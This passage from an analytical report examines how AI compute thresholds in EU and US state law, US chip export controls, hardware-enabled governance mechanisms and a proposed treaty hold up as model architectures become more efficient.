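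The European Union's threshold is ten times lower. Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models (European Commission, *Article 51*, as of July 2026). Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that the model is less capable than its compute suggests, but it bears the burden of proof and must meet the duties in the meantime. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria that include the number of parameters and the size and quality of the data (Mishcon de Reya, *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*).

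California, New York and Illinois all set their threshold at 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". In all three states, a company that trains a model above the threshold has some duties, and it has more if its revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The table draws on AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315.

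| Law | Threshold | Main duties above it | Extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report incidents, keep the model secure | No revenue test | In force, with fines since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Transparency report for each new model, incident reports within 15 days | Published safety framework, summaries of risk assessments | In force since January 2026 |
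| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours | As in California, plus registration with the state | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | As in New York | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | Registration from 2027, framework and audit from 2028 |

The audit is the first that any US law requires of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Congress could still override all three state laws. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a proposal from June to do so, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes another from September.

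### What a change of architecture does to the count

Suppose a developer trains a model with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, either as a dense model or as a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model with a tenth of its parameters active. The 6ND rule, counting only active parameters, gives

```
dense    6 × 10¹² × 2×10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP
MoE      6 × 10¹¹ × 2×10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP
```

The dense model is above all four thresholds, while the MoE model is above only the European one. If the MoE model were trained on 15 trillion tokens, it would use 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and be below all four.

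The lower count is correct because the MoE model does only a tenth of the arithmetic, but its capability doesn't fall by the same factor. According to the estimates in the section on algorithmic progress, an MoE model matches a dense one trained with 2, 7 or 20 times as much compute. By these estimates, the MoE model above would match a dense model trained with 2.4 × 10²⁵, 8.4 × 10²⁵ or 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Only the highest of these figures is above the American threshold, and all three estimates come from much smaller models.

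Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active per token. It would need about 160 trillion training tokens to pass 10²⁶ FLOP, while a dense model with the same total number of parameters would need about 6 trillion.

Unlike the state laws, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count operations. The guidelines limit the 6ND rule to "some dense large language models". For other networks, developers multiply the number of training passes by the operations in each pass. This method works for MoE models and hybrids, and would work for any later network trained in the same way.

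A footnote in the guidelines appears to misstate when the 6ND rule is accurate. Its condition is that a model has far more parameters than a twelfth of the tokens in its context, which is true of practically every language model. The condition in the 2020 paper that the Commission cites uses the model's width instead of its parameter count. In a standard Transformer with L layers of width d, the weights need about 24Ld² operations per token in the forward pass, and attention over n tokens adds about 2Lnd. The ratio of attention operations to weight operations is therefore n/(12d). For a width of 8,192 and texts of 131,072 tokens, the ratio is 1.3, so the true count would be more than twice what 6ND gives. The gap would be smaller for the shorter texts used in most training, and for hybrids with few full-attention layers.

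Developers can also estimate the count from their hardware:

training compute = number of chips × seconds × peak speed × share of peak achieved

The Commission's example model took 370,000 H100-hours to train, or about 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP at an assumed 50 per cent of the chip's 989 TFLOP per second peak. A 4-bit multiplication counts the same as a 32-bit one. Developers can exclude operations that recompute values to save memory, as in FlashAttention. The Commission accepts an error of 30 per cent either way, which is small compared with the tenfold difference between the dense and MoE models.

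### Distillation

Distillation trains a model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the parent. Under the Commission's guidelines, the student's developer must count the compute used to generate training data that isn't public, including any data it throws away. It need not count the compute used to train the parent.

Suppose the MoE model above writes 10 trillion tokens and a developer keeps the best tenth to train a dense student of 20 billion parameters. Writing takes 2 FLOP per active parameter and token:

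```
writing the data        2 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³       = 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP
training the student    6 × 2×10¹⁰ × 10¹²     = 0.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP
```

The total is about a fifth of the European threshold. Adding the parent's 1.2 × 10²⁵ would put the student above it.

The rules are less clear when a company distils its own model. The guidelines treat a provider's later development of a model as part of the same model, and Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) concludes that smaller variants of a general-purpose model keep that status. But the rule that leaves out the parent's compute applies even then, and a student that starts from new weights could reasonably count as a new model.

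An early New York State Senate bill covered any model distilled from a frontier model. The version that passed in June 2025 covered such a model only if its compute cost more than $5 million, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The governor signed that version in December 2025 but negotiated an amendment, which became law in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended act has no distillation clause. Like California's and Illinois's laws, it counts "material modifications" to an earlier model, a phrase that fits fine-tuning better than training a new student model.

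Under a separate European test, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. That threshold would be 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the dense model above and 4 × 10²⁴ for the MoE model, so this rule is stricter for companies that modify the MoE model.

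### Reasoning training

All three state laws explicitly include reinforcement learning, the method used for reasoning training. The European rules include all compute that directly changes the model's weights, as well as compute used to generate private training data, which should cover the model's practice attempts. Developers don't have to count the compute used to train a separate model that scores those attempts.

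Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the main training run. At the time, fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent to a model's compute, and 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of for a language model. Developers also repeat fine-tuning many times, which makes it tedious to track. Reasoning training can use much more compute. Generating a token and then training on it takes about 8 FLOP per active parameter, so reasoning training would add a tenth to the MoE model's training compute after 1.5 trillion tokens, or 150 million attempts of 10,000 tokens each.

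Including that tenth barely improves the measure, because a complete count of operations can still miss most of a gain in capability. The count rises only from 1.2 × 10²⁵ to 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that reasoning training is worth a tenfold increase in compute. Heim and Koessler gave a range of 5 to 20 times for improvements made after the main run.

### Compute spent on answers

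*Beyond Training* (2026) points out that none of these laws imposes a duty based on the compute a model uses when it answers. If the MoE model writes a trillion tokens a day for its users, it uses 2 × 10²³ FLOP a day and matches its training compute in 60 days. None of this compute counts towards a threshold, but it would if the developer used the output as private training data.

A user who lets a model work on a problem for a million tokens instead of a thousand may get a much better answer, but the model's legal category stays the same. This matters most for models just below a threshold. The provider of a model above the European threshold has to keep assessing risks for as long as the model is in use, so it has to consider what the model can do with more time.

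Internal use is another gap. *Beyond Training* criticizes the AI Act's exceptions for models that developers use only internally. The state laws are stronger here because they require large developers to send regulators summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months.

### An unstable proxy or a first filter

Hooker (2024) argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Better data, training methods and architectures keep changing what a given amount of compute can achieve, and researchers are bad at predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Hooker added that no government had justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over any other number, and that vague definitions of a FLOP left room for manipulation. The Commission's counting rules have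 since resolved some of the vagueness about what counts as a FLOP.

One of Hooker's main examples is weaker than it looks. Llama 3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has 22 times as many parameters. But Llama was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion, so Falcon used only about five times as much training compute. Compute was a better guide to performance than parameter count, though the weaker model still used more of it. Hooker also worked for Cohere, a model developer with a stake in the rules. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* makes similar recommendations.

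Heim and Koessler agree that compute is a crude measure of risk, but they defend it as a first filter. A developer can estimate it before training starts, which isn't possible with a capability test, and cloud companies can check it without seeing the model. Compute also rises with cost, so small developers are usually exempt. They think crossing the threshold should lead to oversight and testing, and the test results should determine which safety measures the developer needs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly warns regulators against using compute to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead.

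This defence works well against false alarms, because testing can clear a harmless model, but dangerous models below the threshold may never get tested. Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust. Regulators might not have that time after a change like the one from the LSTM to the Transformer. With a 352-fold efficiency gain, a model equivalent to one trained with 10²⁵ FLOP today would need 2.8 × 10²² FLOP. That is less than the 10²³ FLOP that the Commission uses as a sign that a model is general-purpose.

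### Who benefits from efficiency

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of cheaper training. More developers can reach a given level of performance (the access effect), and every developer can reach a higher level with the same budget (the performance effect).

If methods become ten times as efficient, a developer with 10²⁴ FLOP can match an older model that took 10²⁵ and remain below the European threshold. A developer with 10²⁶ FLOP can build what would previously have taken 10²⁷. The largest developers therefore still find new capabilities first, including dangerous ones. A fixed threshold still covers these developers, but not the smaller ones who gain the same capabilities later. Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments use the time before the capabilities spread to prepare defences.

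The lead shrinks when a task has a ceiling, since the leaders can't improve much on a nearly perfect score. Its size also depends on whether everyone gets the new methods. Leaders who keep their methods secret increase their lead, while those who publish their weights let others skip the cost of training.

The interval may be short. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later Mosaic said it could match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of the price.

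### Which repairs survive a new architecture

The simplest fix for an outdated threshold is to change the number. The AI Act requires the Commission to change it when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary, but the threshold was still 10²⁵ floating-point operations in July 2026, almost two years after the act entered into force. At Epoch AI's estimated efficiency gain of threefold a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability would have fallen about ninefold in that time. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can make them. An earlier draft would have let the Attorney General adjust part of the definition by regulation, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

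It is also unclear whether regulators should raise or lower the threshold. Greater efficiency is a reason to lower it, but *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10²⁶, which is a reason to raise it. No single threshold suits two architectures that differ greatly in efficiency, because one low enough for the more efficient architecture would also cover many weak models built on the other. Hooker's proposal to set the threshold at a percentile of each year's models would keep the workload manageable, but if regulators ranked models by compute, those with an efficient new architecture would still be near the bottom. Changing the threshold therefore works when efficiency improves slowly, but not when a new architecture suddenly replaces the old one.

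Capability tests still work after any change of architecture, because they measure what a model does. The AI Act already allows for them, since a model with high-impact capabilities falls under the stricter rules whatever its compute. But without further rules from the Commission, only compute triggers the duty to notify, so a very efficient model could go unnoticed until the Commission or its scientific panel identified it. Tests also can't be run until after at least some training, and their results depend on how much compute the tester lets the model use.

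Regulating the developer would work well despite changes like MoE and hybrid architectures, because the same large companies have adopted them. The $500 million revenue test still depends on training compute, since it applies only to companies that have trained a model above 10²⁶ operations, and the safety framework covers only their models above that threshold. A law could instead require every company above a certain revenue or research budget to test all its leading models. That would cover efficient MoE models and distilled models, and regulators would know in advance which companies to watch.

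Such a law would still miss a small group with a radically better algorithm, which is the case Byrnes expects. A group training on one gaming GPU would have too little revenue and use too little compute to trigger any duty. A capability test could identify its model, but only after training, and only if somebody knew to run one.

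## Export limits and controls built into chips, 2022 to 2026

Developers need chips even if they stay below every legal threshold, and since 2022 the United States has restricted who may buy the best ones. Export rules apply before a model exists, so they don't rely on developers to count the operations they use. But the rules must define a powerful chip, and that definition depends on guesses about what hardware neural networks will need.

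### From link speed to processing performance

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security first defined which chips to restrict in October 2022, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It wanted to stop China from using advanced chips for weapons design, military planning and mass surveillance. A chip needed a licence for China if its links to other chips carried at least 600 GB per second and its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, was at least 4,800.

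The second limit existed because large training runs need fast links between chips. Nvidia satisfied the rule with the H800, which had slower links but the same arithmetic speed. By December 2024, DeepSeek had adapted a model to those links.

By then the bureau had already dropped the link limit. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced simpler criteria and applied them to more countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out the formula, which counts a multiply-and-add as two operations:

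total processing performance (TPP) = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

performance density = TPP / chip area in square millimetres

Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second on a chip of 826 square millimetres. Its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its performance density is 4,992 / 826 = 6.0. In 8-bit arithmetic the A100 is twice as fast, but each operation counts for half as much, so the TPP is the same.

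The strictest category starts at a TPP of 4,800, or at 1,600 if the density is at least 5.92. The A100 is just above the 4,800 and 5.92 thresholds. The density test keeps companies from replacing one large chip with several small, equally advanced ones. A second category covers data-centre chips with a TPP of 2,400 to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

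The TPP formula doesn't refer to convolution, recurrence or attention. The rule explicitly covers GPUs, TPUs, reconfigurable chips and ASICs, so a chip that runs only one architecture is not exempt. By Etched's 2024 figures, its Sohu chip would have had a TPP of about 78,000, five times that of the H100. TPP, like the TPU, has outlasted several changes of architecture because the new architectures all kept matrix multiplication. TPP would be a poor measure of a chip like Extropic's Z1, which gets its results from bits that flip at random.

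### The H20 and memory bandwidth

After the 2023 rule, Nvidia designed the H20 for China as a version of the H100 that does only 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second. This gives it a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9, just under the limits of 2,400 and 3.2. But the H20 has more memory than the H100 (96 GB compared with 80 GB) and more memory bandwidth.

The figures below for the H200 and AMD's MI325X come from *BIS Reverses Course*, a blog post by the data-centre company Introl. The other figures follow from the chipmakers' specifications.

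| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | Ridge point, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,039 | 153 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 37 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | 295 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | 206 |
| MI325X | 20,800 | 6,000 | 217 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | 281 |

By TPP the H20 is less than a sixth of an H100. Whether a user would notice depends on the balance between prefill and decode. Suppose one user sends Llama 3 70B a prompt of 8,000 tokens and gets an answer of 1,000 tokens, with the weights in FP8 and both chips at their theoretical limits:

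```
          prefill    decode             total
H20       3.8 s      1,000 × 17.5 ms    21.3 s
H100      0.6 s      1,000 × 20.9 ms    21.5 s
```

The H20 is much slower than the H100 at reading the prompt but slightly faster at writing the answer, so their total times are nearly equal. With more users, the H100's faster arithmetic becomes useful, and it overtakes the H20 in decode at about 44 simultaneous users if KV caches are ignored. The caches favour the H20, because reading them takes memory bandwidth however many users there are. Mixture-of-experts models also favour the H20, and DeepSeek-V3's experts stay limited by memory bandwidth until there are about 1,400 users.

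The H20 became more valuable as companies turned to reasoning models and agents, which generate long outputs. It also became more useful for training, because reasoning models generate many long attempts during training. The 2023 metric suited a period when the main concern was one large training run on existing text.

US officials responded in two ways. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added controls on high-bandwidth memory stacks that deliver more than 2 GB per second per square millimetre, as every stack then in production did. The controls made it harder for Chinese companies to build their own accelerators, but they did not cover memory already packaged with a processor, as in the H20. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip matching its memory or link bandwidth, but it relented that summer.

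In January 2026, a rule that loosened the controls added memory bandwidth to the published criteria for whole chips. On 8 December 2025, President Trump had announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China if the US government received 25 per cent, according to JD Supra, a legal publisher. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then introduced case-by-case review of licence applications in place of a presumption of refusal. To qualify for this review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second, and must already have been on sale in the United States. Shipments to China may not exceed half of those to American customers, and an independent US laboratory must test samples.

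The H200 has more than three times the TPP of the A100, which the original rule kept out of China. That reversal was a policy choice and isn't explained by any change in neural network architecture. The new bandwidth limit fits current models better than TPP alone, but it counts only traffic to DRAM, so it doesn't measure the on-chip memory that makes Nvidia's Groq 3 fast.

### Renting chips abroad

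A company can also use chips abroad without importing them. In May 2026 guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that they need a licence to supply companies headquartered in China, even when the chips go to another country. The Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, extends the controls to data centres abroad that rent significant computing power to such companies. Because buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil might pass chips on, it also requires licences for shipments to those countries, with an exception for American companies. Such smuggling is a serious problem for the controls, but it does not depend on architecture.

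"Significant" means a combined TPP above 12 million in one data centre or a group of linked ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is equal to about 758 H100s. Running at 40 per cent of peak, they would do

7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 0.4 × 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year

This is close to the European training threshold and enough to train a model like DeepSeek-V3 in about four months. Like the legal compute thresholds, the limit therefore becomes less effective as architectures become more efficient.

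The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social networks, because the bureau considers them less of a threat. Data-centre operators can't tell from a chip's TPP whether it is ranking adverts or training a language model, so they have to find out what their customers are running.

### Specialized designs from older factories

The United States also limits what Chinese factories can make by restricting the equipment they can buy, and it limits what foreign factories can make for Chinese customers. Manufacturing processes have names such as 12 nm or 5 nm, and a smaller number means smaller transistors, so more fit on each chip. A foreign factory must presume that a logic chip made at 16/14 nm or below is a controlled data-centre chip, unless a trusted designer vouches for it or the transistor count is low enough. According to Morrison Foerster, the November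 rule narrowed the options for rebutting that presumption.

These limits would matter less if a better design could make up for larger transistors. *Defying Moore*, a study in *Communications of the ACM*, argues that it can. The study first estimates how much a design gains from moving from 12 nm to 3 nm. Arithmetic becomes 14.5 times as fast, since 6.7 times as many circuits fit in the same area and each runs 2.2 times as fast. Memory bandwidth doesn't improve, because it depends on the memory stacks. Work held up by other delays speeds up about 2.6 times on a middle assumption. For a language model that spends 64 per cent of its time on arithmetic, 26 per cent waiting for memory and 10 per cent on other delays, the gain is

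1 / (0.64/14.5 + 0.26/1 + 0.10/2.6) ≈ 2.9

Naively extrapolating Moore's law, the historical doubling of transistor counts, would give an eightfold gain. The gain is even smaller for work limited mainly by memory, such as decode.

The study then models Galileo, an accelerator that drops features neural networks don't need, such as 64-bit arithmetic, and sends data directly between its small cores instead of having each core request it. The comparison uses six standard tests, and the table gives average speeds relative to the Nvidia chip.

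| Simulated 12 nm design | Compared with | Inference speed | Training speed | Energy efficiency in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7, 498 mm² | A100 (7 nm) | 2.5 times | 2.2 times | 6 times |
| G5, 830 mm² | H100 (5 nm) | 1.4 times | 1.1 times | 3 times |

Nobody has built either design, so their speeds come from a simulation. Nvidia's come mostly from published results on real chips, so they reflect the inefficiencies of real software. BERT is the only Transformer among the six tests, which also include image recognition, a recommender and a recurrent speech model. G5 trained BERT more slowly than the H100 did. *Defying Moore* attributes this to the H100's 8-bit arithmetic, which a 12 nm chip could also adopt, but the study did not test one that did.

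All the comparisons also use single machines, but large models need many chips. G5 has 32 GB of memory, so Llama 3 70B in FP8 would need three G5s, while one H100 is enough. The study treats communication between machines as a separate problem, though DeepSeek found that it takes up a large share of the time for mixture-of-experts models.

The export rules would cover the designs. G7 has a TPP of 324 × 16 = 5,184 and a density of 10.4, and both figures put it in the strictest category. A Chinese company would have to make the chip in China and would also need high-bandwidth memory, which the December 2024 rule restricts. If memory limits performance more than transistors do, as the study argues, this restriction is a serious obstacle, and controls on memory matter more than controls on factories.

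Taalas's HC1 is a working chip with one model's weights built into its wiring. SiliconANGLE reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made it on a 6 nm process, and that Taalas says it is 73 times as fast as an H200. This is strong evidence that specialization can beat a newer process at running a fixed model. It is weaker evidence against the controls, because 6 nm is one of the advanced processes they aim to deny China. The HC1 also has 53 billion transistors, while a factory can most easily rebut the presumption for chips with fewer than 30 billion. It runs only an 8-billion-parameter model and can't train anything.

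At the speed Taalas reports, the HC1 does about 270 trillion operations per second. Even if each were counted as an 8-bit operation, its TPP would be about 2,200, less than half the A100's. TPP is therefore a poor guide to how fast a hardwired chip can generate text.

A country with older factories can narrow the gap in inference by specializing its chips, but it can't close it, because a company with access to 3 nm can specialize too and still get the extra factor of up to 2.9. Neither Galileo nor the HC1 shows that an older process is good enough for training frontier models.

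### Progress with a limited supply of chips

Sanderson and colleagues concluded that hardware controls are "no silver bullet", because researchers with few chips can still find and use methods that help at any scale. But they also judged controls "not entirely futile". The largest gains came from methods that need scale, and controls should slow the work of testing and refining those methods.

Their main example is DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.8 million GPU-hours to train on H800s. Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model that performed about as well or worse, took 30.8 million on H100s. Sanderson's team acknowledged that the models differ in many ways besides architecture. The example supports both halves of the conclusion, since DeepSeek came close to the frontier despite the controls, yet its chief executive said the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

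The evidence for progress that doesn't depend on scale is thin. In the team's own experiments, the combined gain from such methods fell from 3.5 to 1.8 when the model grew from about 50 million to 110 million parameters. It is unknown whether the gain would keep falling in larger models.

Even a gain that holds at every size may not help the restricted country catch up, because its rivals can use the same method on more chips. Sanderson's team added that organizations with more compute can also run more small experiments, and so may find more of these methods. Export controls can therefore preserve a lead without stopping progress, but they would do little to permanently prevent the restricted country from gaining a particular dangerous capability.

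### Functions built into the chip

Export rules limit who can get a chip but do little to control what happens to it afterwards. Several researchers have proposed building functions into chips that would let the maker or a regulator check where a chip is, how much it is used, or what it is used for.

Location checks are the simplest controls built into chips. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within two milliseconds must come from less than 300 km away. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location verification on controlled chips. The November 2026 rule relies instead on exporters, factories and data centres to investigate their customers. A location check works the same way whatever neural network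 the chip runs, but it can't reveal who is using the chip remotely.

Usage metering limits how much work a chip can do. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), from RAND, an American policy institute, described "offline licensing", in which a chip stops after a set amount of processing until its owner gets a new licence. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, argued that many chips already contain much of the necessary security technology, though it would need strengthening. A meter can count operations in any network, but metering, like the legal thresholds, relies on a given number of operations producing roughly the same capability from year to year.

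Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to verify what a chip has been training. Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the weights it holds. The developer would keep a record of the training run, and inspectors would repeat parts of it to see whether the record really produces weights with those fingerprints. Inspectors would need to examine only a sample of chips. If a hidden run used 1 per cent of a country's chips, and each of those held a usable fingerprint, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them with a probability of

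1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

Shavit's method works for any network that learns by adjusting weights step by step, which includes every architecture since AlexNet. But it requires a larger sample when architectures are more efficient. An architecture that needed a tenth as many chips would raise the required sample to about 3,000. Mixture-of-experts models could also make the repeated calculation harder to match, because a tiny rounding difference can send a token to a different expert.

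Limits on linking chips would let owners run small models freely but not combine thousands of chips for training. RAND's version, the "fixed set", would allow fast communication only within a predetermined group. It would work only if dangerous models need more chips than the group contains. An Nvidia rack of 72 B200s running at 40 per cent of peak does about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year and could train a model like DeepSeek-V3 in about 19 months. The safe size of a group shrinks as chips and architectures improve, and a group already built into hardware can't easily be made smaller. DeepSeek changed its model to suit the H800's slower links, which suggests that changes in architecture could also weaken these limits.

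Workload recognition would infer what a chip is doing from its power use, memory traffic and communication, without reading the model or its data. Training a dense Transformer looks different from serving one, because training keeps the matrix units busy and exchanges weight adjustments at regular intervals, while decode mostly reads memory. Other models are harder to classify this way. Mixture-of-experts models exchange data between chips in every layer, both in training and in use. Diffusion models do a lot of arithmetic per byte when they generate output. Reasoning training alternates between generating text and adjusting weights, so much of it resembles ordinary use. A classifier built on one year's models would need new examples for the next year's, and would be least reliable for a new architecture.

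*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie and colleagues, 2025) tries to avoid building any such assumption into the chip. It proposes placing a separate, auditable processor beside the accelerator, inside an enclosure that responds to tampering, to check the data and instructions going in and out against rules that the parties can update. Each rule may still depend heavily on assumptions about architecture, although the hardware itself requires almost none.

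The table ranks the functions from least to most dependent on architecture. The updatable processor has no row because its position depends on the rule it enforces.

| Function | What it assumes about future models |
|---|---|
| Location check | Nothing |
| Usage metering | Operations remain a fair measure of capability |
| Fingerprints of weights | Training adjusts weights step by step on many chips |
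| Limits on linking | Dangerous models need more chips than one group holds |
| Workload recognition | Training keeps a recognizable pattern of activity |

The functions are ranked by durability, not usefulness. A location check is the most durable but shows only where a chip is, while workload recognition would be the most informative if it worked. One of the November rule's distinctions, between recommender systems and other AI, depends on recognizing the workload, and the rule leaves that to people.

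All these functions share weaknesses unrelated to architecture. They have to withstand an owner with physical possession of the chip and plenty of time and money. A flaw in a security function could also harm legitimate users, and Nvidia has objected that kill switches in chips would be a gift to hackers. New functions take years to reach data centres, and chips sold without them stay in use for years more. Software updates can add some functions to existing chips, but these are generally easier to defeat than functions built into hardware.

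### A treaty that also limits research

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, proposed much stricter controls in a 2025 draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring of those above 10²². Countries would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a monitored facility. The ban would have covered Llama 3 70B, which was trained with 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

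Unusually, the draft also restricts research. It would prohibit work that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify, which could include better training algorithms and architectures. A limit on chips alone would depend on nobody discovering a much more efficient architecture. Sixteen H100s at 40 per cent of peak do about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year, so an unmonitored cluster of that size would need five years to reach the cap. If a new architecture brought another 352-fold gain, as the Transformer is estimated to have done over the LSTM, one year on that cluster would be equivalent to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the old architecture.

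Research is much harder to monitor than chips. A large cluster needs buildings, power and equipment from a few suppliers, while the experiments that established the Transformer needed only eight GPUs. Inspectors would have to monitor scientists as well as machines, and limit what scientists may publish. Sanderson and colleagues note that attempts to monitor or steer algorithmic research are rare because of practical and political difficulties, including fears of harming innovation.

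Deciding which research to ban is also difficult. FlashAttention made long texts cheaper to process for everyone, and linear attention reduces the energy and memory needed for ordinary uses, but both also make advanced AI cheaper to develop. A ban broad enough to cover the important discoveries would stop much of computer science. AI research would also be harder to restrict than nuclear weapons research, which supporters can cite as a precedent. US law treats nuclear weapon design information as secret from the moment someone creates it, but that secrecy began inside a government programme, and a bomb also needs scarce material that inspectors can track. The methods behind modern AI are already public, and millions of people own a GPU that can run small experiments.

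The treaty also requires the United States and China to cooperate, whereas the November 2026 rule treats Chinese access to computing power as a threat to be limited. Even if both signed it, the treaty might fail in the case Byrnes describes, where a brain-like algorithm can be trained on a single gaming card. MIRI's researchers are right that chip controls can't cover that case, but a research ban would reduce the risk only if enough of the people who could find such an algorithm obeyed it.
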